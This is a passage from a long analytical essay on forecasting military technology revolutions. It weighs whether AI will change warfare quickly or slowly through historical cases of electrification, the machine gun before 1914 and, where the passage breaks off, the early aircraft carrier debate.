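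Kott and Perconti deliberately measured feasibility rather than importance, because it is often impossible to see how much a military technology matters until a large war breaks out. A correct forecast that drones would serve as scouts would therefore get the same score whether drones turned out to be a convenience or the main cause of casualties. The study also left out technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious omission.

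Forecasts about what technology would do for a country may have fared worse. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* calls the Pentagon's 2000 blueprint for lasting military supremacy a joke that the military played on itself. The article is a polemic, and nobody has scored such strategic visions as carefully as Kott and Perconti scored forecasts about devices. The data to do so may not exist. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, judges that the evidence available for forecasting land warfare is inadequate even for deciding what to buy.

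O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts comes somewhat closer to measuring importance. In 2000 he rated 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of perhaps a few percent to a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important battlefield tasks they previously could not even attempt. In 2018 he corrected the ratings.

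| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Corrected in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 raised to high |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 lowered to moderate, 1 raised to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, which is generous given that he changed 10 of the 29 ratings, including every "high" one. The errors mostly support the doubters, because even O'Hanlon, a prominent sceptic about the revolution in military affairs, had expected too much of seven technologies, including chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons.

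An even more sceptical forecaster, who rated all 29 technologies "moderate" without studying any of them, would have been right 24 times by O'Hanlon's corrected ratings, against O'Hanlon's 19. But that forecaster would have missed all three technologies that proved revolutionary: computer hardware, computer software and robotics. O'Hanlon identified the first two. Someone who doubts everything can thus be right about most technologies and still miss the few that matter most.

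These two studies are less independent than they look, because O'Hanlon's book supplied more of Kott and Perconti's forecasts than any other source. O'Hanlon also graded his own forecasts, and the grades depend on when he gave them. In 2018 he described drones as important but confined to niche uses that had not displaced older weapons. Within a few years, drones were causing most Russian casualties in Ukraine.

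O'Hanlon's explanation of his errors is more useful than the grade. He had assessed technologies one at a time, and he found it hardest to foresee how armed forces would combine them. Robotics advanced more than he forecast because small, cheap computers made many other improvements possible and because the wars after 2001 gave forces an urgent reason to experiment. He also failed to anticipate that computers would make modern weapons so vulnerable to hacking, a vulnerability he thought might be the most consequential development of the period.

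The same review may contain the best historical evidence against expecting AI to revolutionise warfare. Computers made revolutionary progress between 2000 and 2020, yet O'Hanlon judged that warfare had mostly changed incrementally. Missile defence, submarine hunting and infantry combat all remained very difficult. Rapid progress in AI might likewise leave much of warfare unchanged. O'Hanlon, however, thought the two decades after 2020 might be somewhat more revolutionary than the previous two, partly because of AI.

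### When evidence should outweigh the base rate

The share of promised revolutions that prove real is a *base rate*, a starting estimate to use before looking at the particular case. A low base rate is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but not a reason to ignore that evidence when it is available.

In the invented example, the doubters dismissed 77 technologies, 5 of which are transformative. Suppose all 77 go through a demanding trial that 80 percent of transformative technologies pass but only 10 percent of duds do. Then 4 of the 5 transformative technologies pass, along with about 7 of the 72 duds. A dismissed technology that passes therefore has a 4 in 11 chance, or about 36 percent, of being transformative. A doubter who still quoted 6.5 percent, the chance before the trial, would be ignoring the trial's result.

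An easy trial would change the odds much less. If half the duds could pass, 36 would, and a technology that passed would have only a 10 percent chance of proving transformative. Many demonstrations of military technology are probably this easy. A working prototype isn't strong evidence of a revolution, because most of the systems that forecasters promised in the 1990s were built and few changed what forces could do.

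O'Hanlon's better forecasts gave specific reasons for doubt. In the 1990s some enthusiasts predicted that new sensors would make the oceans transparent and expose submarines. He pointed out that seawater blocks light and radio waves within a couple of hundred metres at most, and that sonar was already a mature technology. Two decades later submarines were still hard to find. Because he had named a physical limit, anyone could have checked his reasoning, and a sensor that got around the limit would have refuted it.

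The base rate for AI also depends on which technologies it is grouped with. Three of O'Hanlon's 29 technologies, or about 10 percent, proved revolutionary. But two of those were computer hardware and software, and the third, robotics, advanced largely because of them. Grouping AI with computing would give a much higher rate than grouping it with lasers and electric guns, although there are too few cases for a reliable rate. O'Hanlon's ratings also describe what the technologies could do, and he thought war itself had changed much less. One can therefore expect AI to give armed forces abilities they have never had and still doubt that those abilities will decide who wins.

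## The case that AI will change armed forces slowly and broadly, as electricity did

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, thought AI was closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, a submarine or a tank. Both camps tend to treat it as a weapon, or a small family of weapons, that will either succeed or fail. If AI is more like computers than like lasers and electric guns, the machine gun and the aircraft carrier may be poor guides to it.

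The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe turned the comparison with electricity into a theory in *Engines of Power* (2021), a preprint they later revised as a journal article, *Engines of power* (2023). Unlike most doubters, they think AI could change armed forces profoundly. But they think the change could take until around the 2050s, so they also disagree with those who want forces rebuilt now.

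### What counts as a general-purpose technology

Ding and Dafoe take from economists three criteria for a *general-purpose technology*:

- It keeps improving. Every technology improves somewhat, but this kind supports a whole field of research.
- It becomes pervasive, with many kinds of use as well as many users. Screws fail this test, because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things.
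- It depends on complementary inventions, so most of the benefit comes from what people change around it.

Steam engines, electricity and computers meet all three criteria. Aircraft engines keep improving and reward complementary inventions, but they have too few kinds of use. Armies speak of "electrification" and "computerisation", but there is no equivalent word for the effect of aircraft engines.

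Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that being a general-purpose technology is a matter of degree and that a technology can take decades to qualify. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells have much of the potential, but nobody has made them efficient enough to spread. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that economists' lists of these technologies had grown too long for every entry to have been revolutionary. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore partly a forecast, though a fairly safe one now that the same models write software, analyse intelligence and summarise documents.

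### The factory motor

Those who expect AI to change armed forces slowly rely largely on the history of electric motors in factories, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes nineteenth-century factories in which one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

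Manufacturers began to use electric motors in about 1883, and at first they put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually they gave each machine its own motor, which was called *unit drive*. Unit drive let them arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

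By 1919 electricity supplied just over half the power in American manufacturing, but for about three decades output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Over the next ten years that rate rose to more than 5 percent, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute much of this to new plants designed around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. The number of motors in use by 1919 was therefore a poor measure of progress, because the main gains came later.

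The owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay until electricity became cheaper and investment conditions improved in the 1920s. David and Wright also give weight to the end of mass immigration, after which industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise work. The forty-year delay therefore had a lot to do with American wages, utilities and investment, and nothing about electricity itself implies that AI will take the same time.

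### Electricity in armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe extend three claims about factories to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology improves many military activities instead of producing one decisive weapon, that it also strengthens forces indirectly by making industry more productive, and that its largest effects come late.

There is good evidence that electricity changed armed forces broadly. It powered searchlights that guarded harbours, fired ships' guns, and carried orders by telegraph, telephone and radio. On the dreadnought, the new battleship of the 1900s, electrical instruments and communications let officers aim the heavy guns as a single system. The terrible electrical weapons that many people expected around 1900 did not appear. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world, and in 1911 a magazine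 imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores from a distance.

Electricity's indirect effect on armed forces, through factory output, is harder to measure. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war, and the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe credit electrified factories with much of this capacity. They also cite Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight better. But governments were also putting large amounts of money and labour into aircraft plants, and Ding and Dafoe do not estimate how many aircraft would have been built if factories had still run on steam.

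To examine the delay, the preprint traces two uses of electricity, each in one military service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

| Use | First fitted | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900, British fleet | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | 1914, Britain |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, to little effect | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | First World War | 1914, about half the British battle fleet |
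| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s, United States | Vietnam War | 1960s, United States |

Organisation explains some of these gaps. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, another product of electrical science, became important only around the Second World War.

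These dates show a long delay across whole armed forces but a much shorter one for some single uses. The British navy went from its first radios to a patchy worldwide network in 14 years. Submarines, which Ding and Dafoe offer as an example of quick adoption, took about as long, from the first modern one in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies by 1913. Counting from the first electrically driven submarines, in the mid-1880s, would make their adoption look slow too. The last row of the table also stretches "electric firing" to include the minigun, which uses an electric motor to turn its barrels. Radio took half a century, from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to the German air force of 1938, partly because each service had to find its own way of using it.

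### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Civilian industry does most of the development of a general-purpose technology, so armies have to draw on its engineers, equipment and standards. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Ding and Dafoe infer that armies backed by strong civilian industry should gain the most, and test this by comparing Britain with Russia.

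Electricity production per head from 1896 to 1940 is one measure of the strength of each country's electrical industry. By this measure, Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Conscription records also suggest how much Britain's war effort depended on electrical workers. More than 8,000 men appealed against conscription in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Among those who argued that their civilian work served the nation better, electrical workers made up a far larger share than men in chemicals, steel or submarines.

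As military evidence, they cite an encyclopaedia article that put the British and Russian signals systems of 1914 at opposite extremes. At the Battle of Tannenberg that August, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising firms. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, but Russia had few other groups of workers with electrical skills.

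Ding and Dafoe use the submarine as a control case to test whether Russia lagged in adopting electricity because it was poor or its officers were conservative. Submarines reached navies in the same period but had few civilian uses, and Russia kept up much better in them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant vessels in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in all. If poverty or conservatism had caused the electrical gap, they argue, Russia should have lagged as badly in submarines.

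I'm less persuaded by this control than its neatness invites.

A poor country can concentrate its best engineers on 18 boats but not on an army of millions, so poverty could explain both results. Submarines also needed electrical equipment, and according to the preprint, Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines until the war cut off the supply.

The study covers one general-purpose technology, one control and one pair of countries, and it has no direct measure of fighting power. Ding and Dafoe chose electricity because scholars already regard it as the model general-purpose technology, which is another case of selection on the outcome. Their evidence fits the theory in an important case and shows how the process could work. It can't establish how often such technologies transform armed forces or how long they usually take, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single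 case.

### Right about each use, wrong about the whole

If AI resembles electricity, most of its early military uses will be incremental. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet classed electric lighting and the electric firing of guns as "minor uses" in warships. Ding and Dafoe accept this, and argue that the transformation came as such uses accumulated. Even enthusiasts overlooked some major uses. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and campaigned for electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

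Small improvements can produce a large gain if their effects multiply. Suppose a force's effectiveness depends on ten activities, such as scouting, repair and supply, and AI improves each by 10 percent. If the gains multiply, the force becomes about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰). Twenty-five such gains would exceed the tenfold rise that Krepinevich associated with a military revolution, even though each would be incremental on its own. But if the slowest activity sets the pace for the rest, improving the other nine achieves nothing. Factories that bought electric motors but kept their line shafts were closer to this second situation.

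American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran may be similar. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Processing a target is different from striking it, but the gap suggests that processing was no longer the slowest step. Steckler judges that the extra speed brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. A doubter could conclude that AI matters little, while Ding and Dafoe could compare the military to a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shaft.

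Plummer may be right that today's AI mostly speeds up analysis and office work, but that is weak evidence about AI's military effects in the 2050s. One successful drone or targeting program is likewise weak evidence that a general transformation is close.

### Whether AI is spreading faster

Electrification required generators, cables and new buildings, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes how quickly the Pentagon's internal AI platform grew. The platform opened 54 days after the order to launch it, and about six months later it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defence workforce. In May 2026 Google released a new model to the Pentagon and the public on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works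 for Google, which helps to supply the platform.

Those numbers are impressive, but like a count of electric motors in factories, they don't by themselves show whether anyone has reorganised the work. The users had processed about 11 million documents in roughly half a year, or between six and seven each, though they may have used the platform heavily in other ways.

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) challenges the expectation of delay more directly. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilian organisations because rivalry rewards speed, taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of failure, and secrecy hides mistakes. In Gaza, AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. This is good evidence that armies will use AI early, but much weaker evidence that they use it well because,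 as Sullivan also stresses, outsiders cannot check how the systems perform.

Other recent work finds that reorganisation is slower. Steckler reports that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and expects software to spread more easily than autonomous drones. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, attributes the American shortfall to institutions, not technology. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, explain that many AI models never get from the laboratory into a working system, and that in armed forces separate organisations often handle the computing, the modelling and the operations. They also give an example of rapid spread after a long delay. Since the 1970s, expensive weapons have had software that locks onto a target in a camera image. Decades later, Ukraine put similar software on cheap drones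 to defeat Russian jamming, and companies began to mass-produce them.

Unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, AI can write software and help staff rebuild their procedures. GenAI.mil's users had already made 100,000 custom AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. If AI does much of the complementary work, the delay should shrink, although people will still have to decide which unit loses its budget and who may approve a strike.

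AI's delay would not have to be much shorter than electricity's forty years to change the practical advice. Ding and Dafoe count from the breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, in the early 2010s. Counting from 2012, a forty-year delay would last until 2052. The Department of War expects AI to redefine military affairs by about 2036, a delay of 24 years, or 60 percent of electricity's. The preprint cites evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

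### Whether "not yet" can ever be wrong

A forecast for the 2050s cannot be refuted for a long time, and until then its defenders can attribute disappointing results to the expected delay. Ding and Dafoe also say that acquiring a single dynamo does not count as adopting electricity. That standard is sensible, but it allows defenders to dismiss any example of rapid adoption as superficial. They could also push the forecast back to 2062 by counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 instead of from 2012.

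Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not imply a delay either. Bekar and colleagues point out that a slowdown or surge in productivity was inevitable only in the early economic models, whose designers built them to produce that result. The delay is a separate claim about history, and AI could be as general as electricity and still spread in half the time.

The position would be wrong if one AI weapon decided wars between major powers while the rest of their forces stayed much the same, or if AI had transformed most military activities by the mid-2030s. It would also be weakened if a country with a weak civilian AI industry took the lead across many military uses. Horowitz thought commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces, whereas Ding and Dafoe expect strong countries to keep their lead if they have the best links to industry. Some of Ukraine's drones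 run software from an American company, which shows why the terms need to be defined in advance. If an ally's industry counts as a country's own, the prediction becomes much harder to disprove.

Ding and Dafoe also predict that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in weapons. That prediction is somewhat at odds with their advice to treat forecasts of AI's ultimate military effects with "deep scepticism". Most of the drones used in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Much of the toll these drones take therefore comes from cheap airframes, cameras and radios rather than AI, so it is weak evidence against the prediction.

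Armed forces could test the factory comparison without waiting for the 2050s by giving two similar units the same AI tools and letting only one redesign its procedures, staffing and chain of approval. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the reorganized unit should eventually perform much better, though it may do worse at first. If both units improved equally, AI would be less like the factory motor than they suppose.

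## The machine gun: bought by every army, understood by few

In August 1914 the British and German armies provided something close to that test. Each had about two machine guns for every infantry battalion of roughly a thousand men, and both used versions of Hiram Maxim's design. The British assigned their guns to individual battalions, while the Germans assigned theirs to regiments of three battalions, so a regimental commander could put all his guns where he most needed them. The armies also differed in many other ways, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the Germans used their guns so well that people came to believe they had far more of them.

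Every major army had bought the machine gun, though popular accounts often blame the slaughter that followed on generals who had refused to buy it. Most of these armies didn't have a good idea of how to use it or of what the enemy's guns would do to their own attacks.

### How a machine gun stops an attack

Gatling's hand-cranked gun fired about 200 rounds a minute. Maxim's gun needed no crank. The recoil from each shot drove the barrel and breech backwards, which threw out the empty case, stretched a spring and brought up the next cartridge. The spring then pulled everything forward to fire again, and the cycle repeated until the gunner released the trigger. Around the same time, from the late 1880s, armies had small smokeless cartridges, which gave the bullet a faster, flatter flight and no longer marked the gun's position with a white cloud.

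1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015), an encyclopaedia article by Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum, explains how gunners used these qualities. At ranges up to 600 metres, they could set the gun on its mount so that the bullets never rose above a man's head, which they called a fixed line of fire. The gun could fire more than 500 rounds a minute, but gunners usually fired in bursts that came to about 250 rounds a minute.

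Suppose a gun fires along a line that attacking soldiers have to cross. At 250 rounds a minute, about four bullets pass every second. A soldier carrying his kit at two metres a second needs about a quarter of a second to cross the line, so on average one bullet passes while he is in the way. Bullets scatter, and some men will get through. But the gunner doesn't have to see or aim at them, and a second gun farther along the trench can fire across the first gun's line and close the gaps.

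Officers before 1914 knew the machine gun was powerful and estimated that one could replace 40 to 100 riflemen. By rate of fire alone, that is too high, since 17 well-trained British riflemen, each firing 15 aimed shots a minute, would match the gun. But a gun on a steady mount depends much less on the nerves of the man firing it.

### Good reasons for doubt

The French army damaged the machine gun's reputation in 1870, when it went to war with Prussia counting on a secret weapon, the mitrailleuse, which had a cluster of barrels. Kenda (2005), in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, recounts that the secrecy left crews and commanders no time to learn how to use it. The gun weighed about two tons with its carriage and ammunition, so the artillery took charge of it and lined it up in the open beside the cannon. Prussian guns had a longer range and destroyed many mitrailleuses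 before they could fire. At Gravelotte–St. Privat, however, the French hid one battery among their infantry, and it repelled a Prussian attack and inflicted heavy losses. That success was a better indication of the weapon's future, but the French remembered the failures and adopted no standard machine gun until 1899.

Early machine guns were heavy. George Custer left behind four Gatlings, each weighing more than 450 pounds, before the Battle of the Little Bighorn in 1876 because he thought them too hard to haul. The Maxim was lighter, but Project Gutenberg's *The Maxim Gun*, a British handbook, lists 60 pounds for the gun, 48 for the tripod and about 20 for a box holding one filled belt of 250 rounds. A crew in heavy action needed another box every minute.

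The gun was also unreliable. In the Boer War of 1899–1902 British machine guns often jammed, and the Boers, who fought from behind cover, gave them few good targets. At the Modder River the Scots Guards pushed their guns forward with the infantry and lost them to Boer shells in less than five minutes. Kenny (2017), in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, notes that a British committee set up in 1901 to assess machine guns left them out of its discussion. American officers also objected that it was difficult to find the range with a machine gun, because bullets are hard to see, whereas a shell throws up earth where it lands and shows the gunner how to correct his aim.

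All these problems were worse for an attacker. Defenders don't have to carry their guns far, and they can stack ammunition beside them, keep spares and measure the distance to landmarks before anyone attacks. But European armies planned to attack, so they tended to judge the gun by how well it worked in an attack, which was its weakest use. This overlooked the problem of attacking an enemy's machine guns. In 1910, Colonel Walter Congreve, chairing a lecture on machine-gun tactics, complained that the lecturer had not explained how to do this, which mattered more to most officers than how to handle their own guns.

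### What observers saw in Manchuria

In 1904–05 Russia and Japan fought a large war in Manchuria with modern weapons on both sides, and foreign officers observed it. A German correspondent with the Russians described a Japanese attack near Lin-chin-pu in January 1905. The crews of two Maxims waited until some 200 men were 300 yards away, then fired about a thousand rounds in under two minutes and swept the Japanese line away. The Russian commander, Aleksei Kuropatkin, ordered 657 Maxims in 1904 and received 62.

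Kenda compares what five armies heard from Manchuria with what they then did.

| Army | What its officers reported | What it did before entering the First World War |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Kuropatkin wanted many more guns, for attack as well as defence | Went from 64 guns to 118 companies of eight by the end of 1906 |
| Britain | Several observers described guns stopping attacks, but the most senior, Ian Hamilton, wrote little about them | Kept two per battalion and trained riflemen to fire faster |
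| France | Captain Henri Niessel advised using them with the infantry, not as artillery | Voted in 1907 to give them to all infantry formations, but wrote rules only for using them in attack |
| Germany | The General Staff found that they greatly strengthened the defence | Gave each infantry regiment a company of six and each corps commander a further company |
| United States | One observer thought their part in the war "useful but not great", and several people called for a thorough study | Gave each regiment two from 1906, then chose a lighter gun that jammed |

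The observers did notice the guns. HistoryNet calls the notion that the generals of 1914 had failed to note the war's lessons "laughable", which is fair up to a point, but the evidence was mixed. In their first general assault on the fortress of Port Arthur, the Japanese lost about 16,000 men to the Russians' 3,000, and failed. Yet they eventually took Port Arthur, and they won the war by attacking. Brigadier General Launcelot Kiggell told a British staff conference in 1910 that Manchuria had proved that the bayonet, or the fear of it, wins battles. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, argued that better firearms would always help the attacker in the end. Japan's victory supported their views, but they gave too little weight to its casualties.

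Britain chose to have two machine guns per battalion. In 1909 the army's School of Musketry, where Major N. R. McMahon was chief instructor, asked for six. James Edmonds, the official historian, later blamed the refusal on a lack of money. Kenny prefers the account of the historian Dominick Graham, who found that a War Office finance official had offered more guns and that the chief of the General Staff, William Nicholson, had turned them down. Money was short, because the navy and then the artillery came first, but the General Staff did not think extra machine guns were worth asking for.

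McMahon also wanted light machine guns that could go forward with attacking infantry, a less realistic request because no major army yet had a satisfactory one. When the General Staff refused that too, he set about turning each soldier into "a human machine gun", which is why soldiers were trained to fire the 15 aimed shots a minute. Rapid rifle fire was a good substitute while the trained men lasted. By the end of 1914 the army had listed more than 95,000 men as killed, wounded or missing, and their replacements could not shoot like that. A new machine-gun school in France turned out its first gunners within fourteen days.

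The American failure had more to do with organisation. A Forgotten Weapons review of David Armstrong's *Bullets and Bureaucrats* (1982), the standard study of the US Army's early machine guns, points to small budgets and a lack of interest in finding out what the guns were for. Because early guns sat on artillery carriages, the army compared them with cannon and judged them inferior. It carefully stored many of them in forts and issued almost no practice ammunition. The War Department had also told each observer in Manchuria to report on his own branch of the army, and no branch was responsible for the machine gun.

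The US Army had once treated machine guns as artillery, but in 1909 it made the opposite mistake and expected a gun closer to an automatic rifle to do a heavy machine gun's work. After a brief trial it adopted the Benet-Mercié, a French design that was much easier to carry than the Maxim, and only afterwards found that it was less accurate and fired more slowly. The army was still looking for a replacement when war broke out in Europe.

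### Two guns per battalion

People have believed for more than a century that Germany started the war with a huge advantage in machine guns. Small Arms Defense Journal repeats a claim that the German army had some 50,000 in August 1914, though it adds that nobody can verify this. The figure is not credible, because Russia had a larger army and deployed about 5,000 Maxims that year.

A German regiment of three battalions had one company of six machine guns, which makes two per battalion, as in Britain. Some popular accounts also credit the Germans with six per battalion, because they confuse the battalion with the regiment. An additional company at corps level added six guns, but a typical corps had 24 battalions, so the average rises only to 2.25. Kenda judges that the German army both had more machine guns than its enemies and used them better, but for the infantry these numbers don't support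 the first claim. Cornish, writing for 1914-1918-online, finds that all the main armies had guns on a similar scale and that the legend grew out of German skill. British and French soldiers who came under fire from six guns at once assumed that every German battalion had six.

### Whether Haig called the gun overrated

Writers often illustrate the generals' blindness with a remark, usually attributed to Douglas Haig, that the machine gun was "a much over-rated weapon" and that two per battalion were more than enough. Haig commanded the British armies on the Western Front from December 1915.

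Kenny traces the remark to a 1930 memoir by C. D. Baker-Carr, who had founded the machine-gun school in France. Baker-Carr recalled asking for four guns per battalion instead of two, and attributed the reply to an army commander he did not name. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart named Haig that same year. When a journalist challenged him in 1934, Liddell Hart said that Baker-Carr had privately identified Haig to him, based on a minute in his files.

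This is poor evidence, and the surviving letters contradict it. In April 1915 Haig wrote to headquarters that experience had shown each battalion needed at least four machine guns. Horace Smith-Dorrien, who commanded Britain's only other army in France, wrote that "we cannot have too many of them". Both men were answering a proposal to form machine-gun companies, which is not quite the request Baker-Carr described, so a different minute may once have existed. But Baker-Carr is the only witness to it, and he was writing fifteen years later about a man who had opposed his plans.

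Haig shared his generation's faith in the cavalry charge. Kenda quotes him insisting on the moral effect of horsemen charging at speed despite rifle fire. Evidently an officer could believe that and still want more machine guns. The clearest sceptic in the file, a staff colonel named Frederick Maurice, did not question whether the weapon worked, but he doubted that grouping the guns into companies would bring much tactical gain.

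### What the armies learned after 1914

Grouping the guns mattered a great deal. *The Battle of Hamel* (O'Reilly, 2023) describes how two officers at Gallipoli, Jesse Wallingford and John Rose, took charge of the Australian and New Zealand machine guns within weeks of the landing in April 1915. Battalion officers had wanted to use them for every small task. Wallingford and Rose moved them well behind the front trenches and aimed more than a dozen at a single gap of about twenty yards, from at least five directions. Anyone who reached the front trench then came under fire from guns he couldn't see, so the trench was no longer the main obstacle.

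In 1910 the War Office told R. V. K. Applin, the lecturer whom Congreve had criticised, to put his ideas away for ten years. In March 1915, Baker-Carr and George Lindsay, a fellow instructor on the Western Front, sent a questionnaire to every machine-gun officer in the British force. They used the 28 replies to write a manual by July. They also proposed a separate corps of machine gunners. According to Baker-Carr, a clerk told him that the file was marked "no further interest" and was on its way to storage in Le Havre, so he retrieved it and sent it in again. Other officers made similar proposals that summer, and it is not certain whose came first. The army created the Machine Gun Corps in October 1915.

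New methods spread faster once the experts were in one corps. The most ambitious was the *machine-gun barrage*, in which many guns fired together over the heads of their own infantry at areas plotted on a map. At long range, bullets fall steeply enough to hit men behind cover. British and Canadian gunners used barrages to support the attacks on Vimy Ridge and Messines in 1917, and also fired them when infantry sent up flares to warn of a counterattack.

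The effect of the barrages is less certain. Raymond Brutinel, who commanded the Canadian machine gunners, collected statements from German prisoners about heavy losses. Andrew McNaughton, who ran the Canadian heavy artillery, thought most of the bullets hit nothing. After the battle of Valenciennes in November 1918, he had prisoners questioned and reported that none from the counterattacking battalions knew machine guns had been firing at them. Each man's evidence favoured his own weapon. Kenny concludes that both were partly right, since shells did more damage but machine guns could keep up with an advance more easily.

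Light machine guns changed the infantry more lastingly. By 1916 the British and French had begun to issue them to platoons, units of a few dozen men, and the Germans followed with a heavier model in early 1917. A platoon could now pin down a defender with its own fire while some of its men moved closer, which is roughly what McMahon had wanted in 1910. On the Marne, the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front in 1914 and 31.5 in 1918. According to J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer and polemicist, a British division went from 24 automatic weapons, two for each of its twelve battalions, to more than 500.

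Even so, artillery caused most of the deaths in the war. The casualty figures do not separate men killed by machine guns from men killed by rifles. But machine guns could also stop an attack, even when only a few crews had survived a bombardment of thousands of shells. O'Reilly finds that the heaviest bombardment one Australian machine-gun company faced in the war, at Pozières in August 1916, silenced only 4 of its 16 guns. This helps explain why soldiers remembered the machine gun as the weapon that dominated the battlefield.

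### Why it took a war

The best-known explanation is cultural. In *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), John Ellis argued that officers could not accept that a machine might cancel out courage, the cavalry charge and the bayonet. There is good evidence for such attitudes. Edward Spears, then a young cavalry lieutenant, recalled setting up six Maxims on a hill during an exercise, firing blanks at an entire brigade and reporting that he had destroyed it several times over. His brigadier rebuked him for his lack of cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks. But the brigadier may only have meant that real cavalry would have charged the guns from several directions. And in 1910 another cavalry general, Edmund Allenby, predicted an "enormous future" for the weapon.

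Ellis's explanation accounts better for what the armies had in common than for how they differed. German regulations glorified the bayonet charge almost as much as French ones did, and Germany adopted the machine gun later than most, yet it used the gun best in 1914. Kenda attributes this partly to the German army's habit of collecting practical suggestions from its lowest ranks, testing them and teaching the good ones to everybody. The United States was less attached to cold steel than Europe and was the home of Gatling and Maxim, yet it did worst. These two cases suggest that attachment to cold steel mattered less than whether somebody was assigned to experiment with the gun and given the ammunition and authority to do so.

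Kenda puts much of the blame on culture, but finds that weight, unreliability and ammunition supply were the most widespread obstacles. These obstacles don't excuse everything, because a gun too heavy to take into an attack could still stop one, and the armies had ten years after Manchuria to think about that. Production did limit how quickly an army could correct its mistake. When war broke out, Vickers, the main British maker, could build at most 11 machine guns a week. Giving four more to each of the 72 infantry battalions in Britain's first six divisions, as the School of Musketry had asked in 1909, would have taken the company about six months.

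## The aircraft carrier: doubts that were sound in 1925 and out of date by 1942

No branch of the US Army had been responsible for the machine gun, but the US Navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, before it had a carrier in service, and its officers spent the next twenty years testing what carriers could do. Most of its admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war at sea. In 1925 it was reasonable to think that a carrier's aircraft should mainly scout for the fleet, because they had little chance of sinking a battleship, though popular histories treat the admirals' doubts as blindness. That view was no longer correct after the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

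### Mitchell, Sims and the General Board

William "Billy" Mitchell, a general who had led American army airmen in France, came home from the First World War convinced that aircraft would decide the next war and that the battleship was obsolete. He also wanted a single air force to take over army and navy aircraft, as Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had done in April 1918. *A Fundamental Weapon* (Horwood and Price, 2021) describes how this demand mixed a technical question with a fight over who would control naval aviation.

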